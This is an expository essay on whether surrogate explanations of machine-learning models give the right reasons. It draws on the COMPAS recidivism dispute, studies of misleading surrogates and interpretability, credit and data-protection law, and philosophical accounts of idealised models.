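COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on criminal records and a questionnaire. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and counted anything above 4 as "higher risk". It then fitted a logistic regression to predict which of 6,172 defendants got a higher-risk score. These were the main weights:

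| Input | Effect on the log-odds of a higher-risk score |
|---|---|
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | +1.31 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.36 |
| New arrest within the next two years | +0.69 |
| Black (compared with white) | +0.48 |
| Misdemeanour (compared with felony) | −0.31 |
| Each prior offence | +0.27 |
| Female | +0.22 |

ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, even after allowing for the other inputs. In the accompanying news story, it told readers that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

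The 45 percent figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest. For them, the formula gives a chance of 18 percent if they are white and 26 percent if they are Black. With five prior offences, the chances rise to 45 and 57 percent, so the relative difference falls to 26 percent.

The formula cannot be a correct account of how COMPAS works, because it includes whether the person was arrested again, which no one could have known when COMPAS produced the score. Yet a later arrest has a larger weight than race, presumably because it is correlated with questionnaire answers that COMPAS used and the formula lacks. The weight on race could have the same explanation.

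ProPublica sensibly included later arrests to compare people who went on to behave similarly. But with those arrests included, the race weight describes a difference between groups and doesn't show that race, or something closely tied to it, was a reason for anyone's score.

### The objection about age

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that the formula also mishandled age, because it treats everyone in an age band alike. To find out how COMPAS itself handles age, they looked for the lowest score at each age. According to the program's documentation, only being older, or having been older at first arrest, can lower a score. The lowest scores should therefore belong to people with a first arrest and nothing else that raises their score, so these scores should show the effect of age almost by itself.

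The lowest scores formed a smooth curve. Before conversion to the 1–10 scale, the COMPAS general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

The Black defendants had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for the white defendants. ProPublica's formula puts both ages in the same band, but on the curve a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old because of age alone. Since the formula's age bands don't capture this difference, it may appear as an effect of race.

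Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model, and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

The evidence for that conclusion is less clear than it looks. Including race reduced the error in all eight of their comparisons by about 2 to 3 percent, and even a small improvement in fit can correspond to a noticeable effect on scores. If half of all defendants get $d$ extra points for a reason unrelated to the other inputs, leaving that reason out raises the average squared error by $d^2/4$. The difference in error between the two linear models corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.22, or two thirds of the effect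 of age between 27 and 33. Race may again stand in for missing questionnaire answers, so the lower error doesn't show that COMPAS used race. Fisher and colleagues had also found that surrogates could match COMPAS about equally well whether or not they relied on race and sex.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify their own reconstruction. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. They also found that COMPAS depended surprisingly little on criminal history, but this may have been partly their own mistake. In a reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker report that Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, told them the program counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer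 relationship with criminal history.

Even Northpointe's own description of its violence score was misleading. Its guide for practitioners gives a formula in which age is simply multiplied by a weight. After Rudin and colleagues showed that this didn't fit the data, Northpointe replied that the formula was "a clearly informal description" and that the guide was not a technical document.

### Error rates without a surrogate

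ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on a formula for COMPAS. It compared 7,214 defendants' scores with what happened over the next two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

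Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. That is true of these records regardless of how COMPAS works. The makers of COMPAS instead emphasised the kind of agreement shown in the last row. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes them as saying that a given score means roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

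Both sides can be right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that if a higher-risk score is equally reliable for two groups, and the groups have different rearrest rates, the score cannot have equal error rates of both kinds. Let $p$ be a group's rearrest rate, $v$ the share of people with higher-risk scores who have a new arrest, and $m$ the share of people with a new arrest who had low-risk scores. The share of people with no new arrest who had higher-risk scores is then

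$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m).$$

In ProPublica's data, the rearrest rate $p$ is 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the rate for Black defendants were also 39 percent and their $v$ and $m$ stayed the same, their rate of wrongly high scores would fall from 45 to 27 percent. Most of the gap in the first row is therefore associated with the difference in rearrest rates.

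Age may also contribute to the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are about half the size of COMPAS's.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that false-alarm rates can be a misleading measure of fairness, partly because making predictions worse for a group can lower that group's rate. But rearrest records may be biased too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats COMPAS's racial bias as well known and attributes it mainly to these records.

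ProPublica also kept too many reoffenders in its data because of a processing mistake, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake inflates the last row of the table and the values of $p$, but it doesn't affect the first row, which covers only people with no new arrest.

ProPublica's comparison of error rates therefore supports a claim about which people COMPAS's mistakes affect. But to explain why those people got their scores, ProPublica needed either the real formula or a faithful surrogate.

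### Trust in a misleading surrogate

A surrogate can also hide something people would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how this affects trust, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students' most common objections were to race and gender, and the features they most often wanted the model to use were past jail terms and missed court dates.

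The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. The model was a readable list of rules, so some participants could judge it directly. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
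|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All three surrogates had similar fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the differences in trust. Participants' comments suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender in the explanations. They trusted the model when neither appeared, despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

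Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Judges might react differently from students. Still, the students applied the same standard throughout, and the surrogates misled them about whether the model met it. The doctors who liked naive Bayes's sums of evidence also judged an explanation by its content, and they couldn't tell from the content whether the explanation was faithful.

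Someone who wants approval for a model could deliberately produce a misleading surrogate, and a regulator who checked only its fidelity might not notice. One possible safeguard is to let people ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted it, but six people are too few to show how well the safeguard works.

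### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Explanations can also help people predict what a model will do, or notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured these effects separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some could see its formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

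The formula was the model itself, so its reasons were exactly right. The experiments therefore show what people do with a readable, completely faithful explanation, which is the best case for a surrogate.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. In the first experiment, they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this didn't change their estimates. On ordinary apartments, most participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

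To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers used apartments that the model overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was much too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't.

The third experiment found no such difference. Participants had estimated every price before seeing the model, which may have helped them notice the odd apartments. The fourth experiment tested this idea with a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula were again less likely to correct the mistake, but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

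A readable model can be easier to predict even when its mistakes are no easier to catch. The participants were members of the public working on one task, and experts with more time might do better. The researchers themselves found the model's weak point by using the formula, which showed how much the model added for each bathroom.

An unfaithful surrogate could have hidden that weak point. Larger apartments tend to have more bathrooms, so a surrogate based only on floor area might match the model well on ordinary apartments. Someone reading its formula would have no reason to test a small apartment with three bathrooms.

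### Which uses need the right reasons?

A surrogate that gives the wrong reasons can still be useful if people need only its outputs. Suppose a county wants to estimate how many defendants will get higher-risk scores next month. If next month's defendants resemble last month's, a formula that recently matched COMPAS's scores should give a good estimate, however COMPAS actually computes them. The county would need to keep checking the match, because a change in who gets arrested could break the correlations the formula depends on.

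The formula is much less reliable for predicting how a change would affect the score. For a white man with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, ProPublica's formula gives a 45 percent chance of a higher-risk score at age 24 and 18 percent at age 25. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, turning 25 lowers the underlying score by only 0.056 points. The formula may describe the average difference between age groups fairly well, but it is unsuitable for predicting the effect of waiting a few months.

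A surrogate can lead an audit for discrimination to overstate or miss the role of race. ProPublica's formula may have attributed the effects of age and missing answers to race, while the surrogates in the bail study hid the target's use of race. An auditor who can run the target should change the relevant inputs and compare the outputs. Changing race alone may not be enough, because other inputs can carry similar information. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage.

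People also need the real reasons to learn what would reverse a refusal, as in the earlier lending example, or to challenge a decision. Rudin and colleagues describe how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't show that it had affected his score. A surrogate that matched most scores without using the incorrect item would have suggested, perhaps wrongly, that the error made no difference.

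### What the law requires

Some legal rules require disclosure of the factors that a decision actually depended on. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Its official commentary says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that cited the applicant's district as the reason when its model used only income would break this rule, even if the surrogate it used to write the notice matched every past decision.

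The rule requires a lender to name the main factors but not to explain how they counted against the applicant. A surrogate could therefore identify the right factors for a notice and still describe their effects wrongly. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation.

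European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about a customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court also suggested it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A surrogate could give that kind of explanation if it responded to changes in the data as the target does, even if it followed different steps.

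Wisconsin's Supreme Court took another approach to COMPAS in *Loomis*, a 2016 case about the program's use in sentencing. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but required the reports they receive to include a written warning that the program's proprietary status has prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors and determines scores.

Rudin and colleagues argue that judges who rely on a surrogate that gives the wrong reasons cannot combine the score sensibly with other information. For example, COMPAS's recidivism scores leave out the current charge, so a judge who assumed they included it might give a serious charge too little weight. ProPublica's surrogate formula could encourage that mistake because it includes the current charge as a factor.

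## Can a surrogate with the wrong structure still give understanding?

A judge who could read the risk model would not need a surrogate to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends readable models for all high-stakes decisions. Her main argument is that a surrogate that matched a complicated model completely would be that model, so nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs, and if it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are for outputs the model didn't give.

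This argument is about matching outputs, but a surrogate could reproduce every output and still take different steps from the original model. Rudin gives more weight to the case where a surrogate agrees with the model on almost everything but uses completely different features, which she thinks happened in the COMPAS dispute. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

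The argument also applies only to models that are too complicated to read. Rudin distinguishes these from models that are simple but secret, and suspects that COMPAS is simple but secret. A surrogate could in principle recover every rule of such a model, although the surrogate's maker might never be able to confirm that it had.

### How often can a readable model replace a black box?

Following Rudin's advice has little downside if readable models predict as well as the alternatives. One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

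A program called CORELS found the list by minimizing

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also describes a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between black boxes and readable models on that data. In her own work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

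Rudin explains these results by the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are nearly equally accurate. A large, varied set of such models probably includes a readable one. That variety makes a surrogate's reasons doubtful, but it isn't a problem for a readable model used directly, which doesn't have to resemble any other model. Rudin presents this as a theory about why readable models often do well, so each new problem still needs a test.

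Later comparisons support her for many tabular data sets. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets. Generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature, did about as well overall as neural networks. The networks tended to do better with more data and more features. But the typical data set had only seven features, and most networks of known depth had a single hidden layer, so the review is weak evidence about newer networks such as TabPFN.

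Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a small performance gap between black boxes and an additive model on 13 data sets. On average, four kinds of black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for the additive model. The additive model put about a fifth more pairs in the wrong order, which could matter in medicine.

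The accuracy of readable models also depends on the type of task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. It finds a stable ranking for predicting quantities, with explainable boosting machines (additive models that can include pairs of features) and short fitted formulas at the top, but no stable ranking for predicting classes. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), explainable boosting machines outranked XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on one collection of data sets with quantities to predict. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). For open-ended text, no readable model comes close to a large language model.

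Some models that count as readable are hard to read in practice. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the fitted surfaces for pairs of features are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative gives each pair a simple bell-shaped surface, and it was about as accurate as standard additive models on six data sets.

A readable model describes its own calculation faithfully, but it can still misdescribe the world, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Rudin accepts this, and notes that a model built only for prediction includes no assumption about how outcomes arise. The three-rule list shows why it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man, but it doesn't explain why young men get arrested.

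### Judging a model only by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman offered the most permissive defence of false models in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, not separately by how realistic its assumptions are. In his best-known example, we can predict an expert billiards player's shots well by supposing that the player works out the physics of each one, although no player does. Hoffman took a similar view of formulas for clinical judgment.

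Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied in 1992 with a comparison to buying a used car. A sensible buyer who wants a car that drives well will take it for a road test but also look under the bonnet, because a short drive can't cover all the conditions it will be driven in later. Likewise, a surrogate's structure is evidence about how it will perform on untested inputs.

Another objection, from the philosopher Alan Musgrave in 1981, is that "unrealistic assumption" covers several different claims. Someone who ignores air resistance may mean that it hardly affects the falling object, that the theory applies only where air resistance is small, or that they will add it in a later version. Leaving a feature out of a surrogate can mean any of the same three things, and each needs a different test.

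By Friedman's standard, a surrogate meant to explain a model's reasons has to do more than reproduce the model's past outputs. It also has to predict what happens when someone changes an input or an internal part of the model.

### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that surrogates can give significant understanding even though they compute a different function from the target and sometimes give different outputs. His reason is that many successful scientific models also misrepresent their subjects. He does not treat prediction as the only test of a surrogate. On his account, people understand an event if they grasp information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information.

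Scientists call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealisations. Fleisher describes three ways in which they help:

- They simplify. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, which makes the calculation easy.
- They flag what doesn't matter. Setting the interactions to zero signals that they make little difference to the pressure.
- They focus attention on one pattern. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect real bats, but leaving them out makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

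Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME. Its formula is short, it gives unimportant features a weight of zero, and it covers only small changes to one case. He adds that these signs are not proof, since anyone can invent a simple false model.

The comparison with idealized models in physics is weakest on whether false assumptions are flagged. A physicist who reads that molecules don't interact knows that this is false and why the model assumes it. A zero weight in LIME, however, can mean that the target ignores the feature, or that the feature matters only for larger changes. It can also come from LIME's own settings, as Garreau and von Luxburg showed with a feature that the target used everywhere. An applicant who sees a zero weight on missed payments can't tell which of these explains it.

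Fleisher considers the worry that a surrogate might be a "just-so" story. He replies that scientific models raise the same worry, and that we should judge surrogates by the same standards, such as predictive power. He concedes that successful uses may still be rare, and claims only that nothing rules them out in principle. He could have added that surrogates are often easier to test than scientific models, since an analyst can query the model being explained.

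### Why the gas law succeeds

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows only that surrogates aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. The gas law achieves it because physicists can work out what the false assumption costs. With pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount of gas $n$, temperature $T$ and a constant $R$, a more accurate law is

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + \frac{BP}{RT} + \dots$$

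The virial equation writes $PV_m/RT$ as $1 + B/V_m + \dots$, where $V_m$ is the volume per mole, and the ideal gas law keeps only the 1. The coefficient $B$ reflects the interactions between molecules, and for carbon dioxide at 25 °C it is about −123 cubic centimetres per mole. The first correction, $B/V_m$, is then about half a percent at atmospheric pressure but about 25 percent at 50 times that pressure. A physicist therefore knows at which pressures the law is accurate enough to use.

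Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shortcut overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. It might have been harmless for another purpose, but people were using the model to decide who was responsible.

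An idealisation can therefore be safe for one purpose and misleading for another, and its users need to know which purposes it is safe for. Sullivan writes that the gas law works mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. But many people who receive explanations of machine-learning models know little about how those models work.

She also proposes tests of whether a surrogate has kept what matters. The simplest requires the surrogate to give the same output as the target for every input. Another, called elimination, takes the target's input, removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, and requires the target's decision to stay the same.

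Elimination would reveal the error in the earlier surrogate, which approved loans by district although the lender's model used only income. The surrogate treats income as irrelevant, but if an analyst replaces every applicant's income with the average, the model gives them all the same answer, so some decisions change.

But the test has gaps. A surrogate that treats every feature as relevant passes automatically, since there is nothing to remove. And if a lender approves anyone who has either savings or a guarantor, an explanation for an applicant with both passes even if it names only one of them.

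### Surrogates as toy models

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares small decision trees and rule lists with toy models, the simple models that scientists use to get a basic grasp of a subject. He doubts that surrogates fit the usual kinds of idealisation. In one kind, scientists simplify a model because they can't yet handle the full version, and hope to restore the detail later. Restoring the detail to a surrogate would only bring back the unreadable model it was meant to explain. Another kind keeps only the factors that make a difference, but equally accurate surrogates may use different features.

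Páez concludes that a surrogate's value comes from what people can do with it, such as using the target successfully and drawing correct conclusions about what would happen if an input were different. Its value can't come from sharing the target's structure. He requires that the surrogate approximate the target's performance reasonably well and that user studies show people can understand it. Researchers often skip these studies. Páez cites a survey that found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations.

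His two conditions are weaker than his definition of understanding. The district surrogate matches every recorded decision, and people could easily learn to use it, but they would then be wrong about what happens to someone who moves house. A user study would reveal this error only if it compared people's answers with the target's outputs, including its outputs when inputs are changed.

Páez also says that many surrogates can be equally good because there is no known ground truth to check them against. But the target does follow some definite procedure, even if nobody can read it.

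### From the model to the world

A surrogate might also help people understand the model's subject, such as a disease. In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argued that link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its subject, hinders this kind of understanding more than the model's opacity does. Dermatologists have long known that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to an established body of knowledge. A network said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no comparable support.

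People who use a surrogate to learn about the world need evidence linking the surrogate to the model and the model to its subject. Either link can hold without the other. For example, a perfectly faithful account of the pneumonia networks would still have been a poor guide to treating asthma.

Páez suggests that patients could use a decision tree fitted to a diabetes-risk model to decide which habits to change. The model's inputs were prescriptions, diagnosis codes and demographic details. Suppose a prescription for a cholesterol drug raises the predicted risk. A patient could lower the prediction by giving up the drug, but this wouldn't make diabetes less likely and might harm the patient's heart. The tree could therefore describe the model accurately and still lead patients to make dangerous changes. Páez acknowledges that such trees don't supply the causal information that patients need.

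### Naive Bayes as an idealisation

Naive Bayes fits the idealisation defence better than most surrogates do. Its main false assumption, that features are independent within each class, is explicit in the formula. Analysts can also calculate the error it causes. As shown earlier, the true odds equal the naive Bayes odds multiplied by a ratio that measures how differently the features depend on each other in the two classes. Multiplying by this ratio corrects the naive Bayes odds, just as the correction to the gas law adjusts for its idealisation.

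Suppose naive Bayes gives odds of 16 to 1 for a disease and the ratio is one quarter, so the true odds are 4 to 1. The diagnosis stays the same, so the false assumption is harmless to a doctor who only wants the more likely disease. But the true probability is 80 percent rather than 94, which matters if the treatment is risky enough to require 90 percent. In either case, the evidence weights may also count one finding twice.

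Analysts can relax the assumption in steps, as in tree-augmented naive Bayes, much as physicists add terms to the gas law.

However, knowing that the independence assumption is false doesn't tell us how large the ratio is. Estimating it requires knowing how often combinations of features occur, and with many features, most combinations are too rare for their frequencies to be estimated reliably. Simple measures of dependence aren't a reliable substitute, since they barely predicted how naive Bayes compared with its rivals in Domingos and Pazzani's experiments. A patient looking at a nomogram may not even know that the method assumes independence.

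A naive Bayes surrogate can also be wrong in a way that its formula doesn't reveal. In the example with the copied feature, the target used A and C, while the surrogate also gave weight to B. A reader who knows the independence assumption can suspect that A and B overlap, but can't tell from it that the target ignores B. Other fitted surrogates have the same problem, and often have no stated assumption that would make a reader suspicious.

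### Measuring and reporting the distortions

Analysts can measure some of these distortions. Selbæk and Hammer test an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's outputs. They turn the explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves without fitting any weights, and compare the total with the model's output on new cases. They tried this with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. The last two draw such curves directly. Partial dependence sets a feature to each value in turn and averages the model's output over all cases, while accumulated local effects adds up the results of small changes to the feature close to real cases.

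| Explanation method | $R^2$ against the model's outputs |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 |
| LIME | 0.540 |

The sum of SHAP's curves therefore leaves out about a fifth of the variation in the model's output, partly because separate curves can't show the effects of features acting in combination.

Refitting the weights helps show what went wrong. It raised LIME's score to 0.762, so much of LIME's error came from making effects too small. For partial dependence, refitting gained almost nothing when the features were independent, but it improved the score by between 4 and 59 percent, depending on the type of model, when they were strongly correlated. A large gain is therefore a sign that correlated features may have distorted the curves.

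This is still a test of outputs, so in the earlier example where the target used only $x_1$, an explanation that gave all the credit to $x_2$ would score 0.92. A useful report would therefore also cover interventions. For the district surrogate, it could state that the surrogate matched every recorded decision, but changing only an applicant's district changed the surrogate's answer and never the lender's.

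With that information, an analyst could use the surrogate for forecasts, and an applicant would know not to move house. But the lender still couldn't cite the district in a refusal letter, and the report would cover only the changes someone had thought to test.

Such a report takes work to produce, and it is unnecessary if a readable model predicts equally well. Rudin suggests that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a model that needs no surrogate.
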